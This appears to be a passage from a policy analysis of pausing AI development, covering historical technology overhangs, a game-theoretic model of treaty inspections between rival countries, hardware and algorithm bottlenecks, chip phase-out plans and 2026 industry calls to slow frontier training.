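For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies. He looked for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted and that then caught up because an important input had improved in the meantime. He found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and made little further progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft by then, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The first record-breaking jet car appeared in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it did not quite return to the earlier trend before another long pause. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record. If it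 had been more valuable, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner.

Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered. The next generation of cable needed three separate improvements to work together, so it came late and brought a large gain. Because the delay was technical, it is a poor precedent for a government ban, but it resembles Yudkowsky's machine that needs all its parts. An algorithm might be delayed in the same way while its hardware kept improving.

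Heninger suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then later resumed them under strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and drives talented people into other work. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

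His search is useful but limited evidence against treating rapid catch-up as the default. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay objects that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. Few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on one general-purpose input, so history may contain few fair tests.

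#### A pause with a shrinking margin

Surplus hardware could also make a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes research, it reaches the leader's frozen position faster the longer the pause has lasted, because it has more compute. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, and the leader would have the same amount of time to discover the cheating and respond.

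Inspections discover cheating at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is:

1 − e^(−m × w)

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both sides observe, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught. Cheating stops being attractive when m × w is at least 0.383. Better monitoring costs money, however, and a country gains only 1.5 from the pause compared with a race. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 for each unit of *m*, neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month:

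shortest workable w = 0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and cooperation is no longer stable after that.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is stable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never stable |
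| Both countries share the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never stable |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive, even though in the main example the leader would still reach the final stage of development first. The more robust general point is that two countries can remain equally far apart in ability while the time available to respond to cheating shrinks.

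A brain-like algorithm would shorten that time in a way that Gan's model does not include. If a country had the algorithm and could train a learner at 80 times human speed, the run would take 140 days, or about 4.6 months. That is less than the 6.9 months that the main example requires, even on the first day of the pause. The country would also need only about 200 H100s, far fewer than a present-day frontier run uses. If the comparison is fair, cooperation would depend on preventing the algorithm's discovery or on much cheaper ways to detect small clusters.

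### A pause when there is already enough hardware

The usual argument about pauses depends on the assumption that a lack of hardware is holding back AGI. That would be true if a human-level learner needed 10^27 FLOP. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year pause, cutting the time for a run of that size from 19 days to under two. Many more companies could also afford such a run by then, so the pause would have created a hardware surplus that did not exist before.

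If training takes 10^24 FLOP, a pause adds little to the ability to train the system, because there is already more than enough hardware. More chips would not speed up training, since the learner can go no faster than 80 times human speed. They would mainly allow more copies to run after training. On the central estimate, the largest data centre could run about 6.5 million copies after two years, compared with 600,000 now. That could make takeoff faster, but 600,000 researchers would already be a very large workforce, and the number of copies would grow less if the pause discouraged investment in chips.

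If a lifetime's worth of computation is enough for human-level learning, both the standard objection to a pause and the standard case for one are much weaker. A limit on large runs would still let people look for a better algorithm on a small cluster. A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* warns that a pause could create a false sense of security while a cheaper and more dangerous design appeared elsewhere. The commenter would allow much less compute for systems that differ substantially from current ones, because a run 1/100 the size could be more dangerous if its design improved faster with scale. To enforce such a rule, regulators would have to inspect algorithms as well as count FLOP.

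A pause might even direct more effort to the search, since researchers who could not train larger models might try new designs. Stein-Perlman doubts this would happen on a large scale. He thinks people who specialise in enlarging models cannot easily switch to inventing algorithms, and that companies would already be making faster progress on algorithms if assigning more staff were enough. A pause could also slow the search by reducing companies' income and denying researchers better AI assistants. The net effect is hard to predict and would depend on whether the breakthrough was more likely to come from a large company or from a group the pause did not affect.

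A pause on hardware would address the surplus more directly. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* presents a plan to stop making chips that can train models and to produce chips that can only run approved ones. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones. According to the plan, such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The plan acknowledges that a small run on one computer may be impossible to detect.

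This plan would eventually remove the overhang, but the phase-out would have to be almost complete. A 10^24 FLOP training run lasting three months takes about 320 H100s, or 0.0016% of the AI chips sold through 2025. If the requirement were as low as Byrnes expects, gaming cards could also do the training, so the phase-out would have to include them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Leading AI companies began to support slower development in 2026, mostly because they feared AI systems would soon automate AI research. In July, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement asking the United States government to help develop ways to control the pace. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario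 Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman supported him the same day, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports. The law firm warns that competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law unless the government protects them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). At the recent growth rate of the largest data centre, hardware would increase by about 15% in that time, which is too little to create much of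 an overhang.

The pause also leaves room for small-scale research, the route that matters most to the lifetime argument. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. Nobody outside the company can easily check the delay, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, and a small experiment would be even harder to check.

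Other parts of the plan depend less on the size of a training run. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The rule would slow AI systems' search for new algorithms, even if each experiment took little compute. It would not affect people at a university, or anyone using an older model. Amodei also proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. They might notice an unusually efficient learner long before it crossed a legal threshold, but only if one of those companies was developing it.

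A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. A limit on ability would apply no matter how much compute a learner used. But someone would have to measure that ability while there was still time to stop. If a fast run took the learner from a child's level to an adult's within days, its developers would have to test it at least daily and be willing to interrupt the run.
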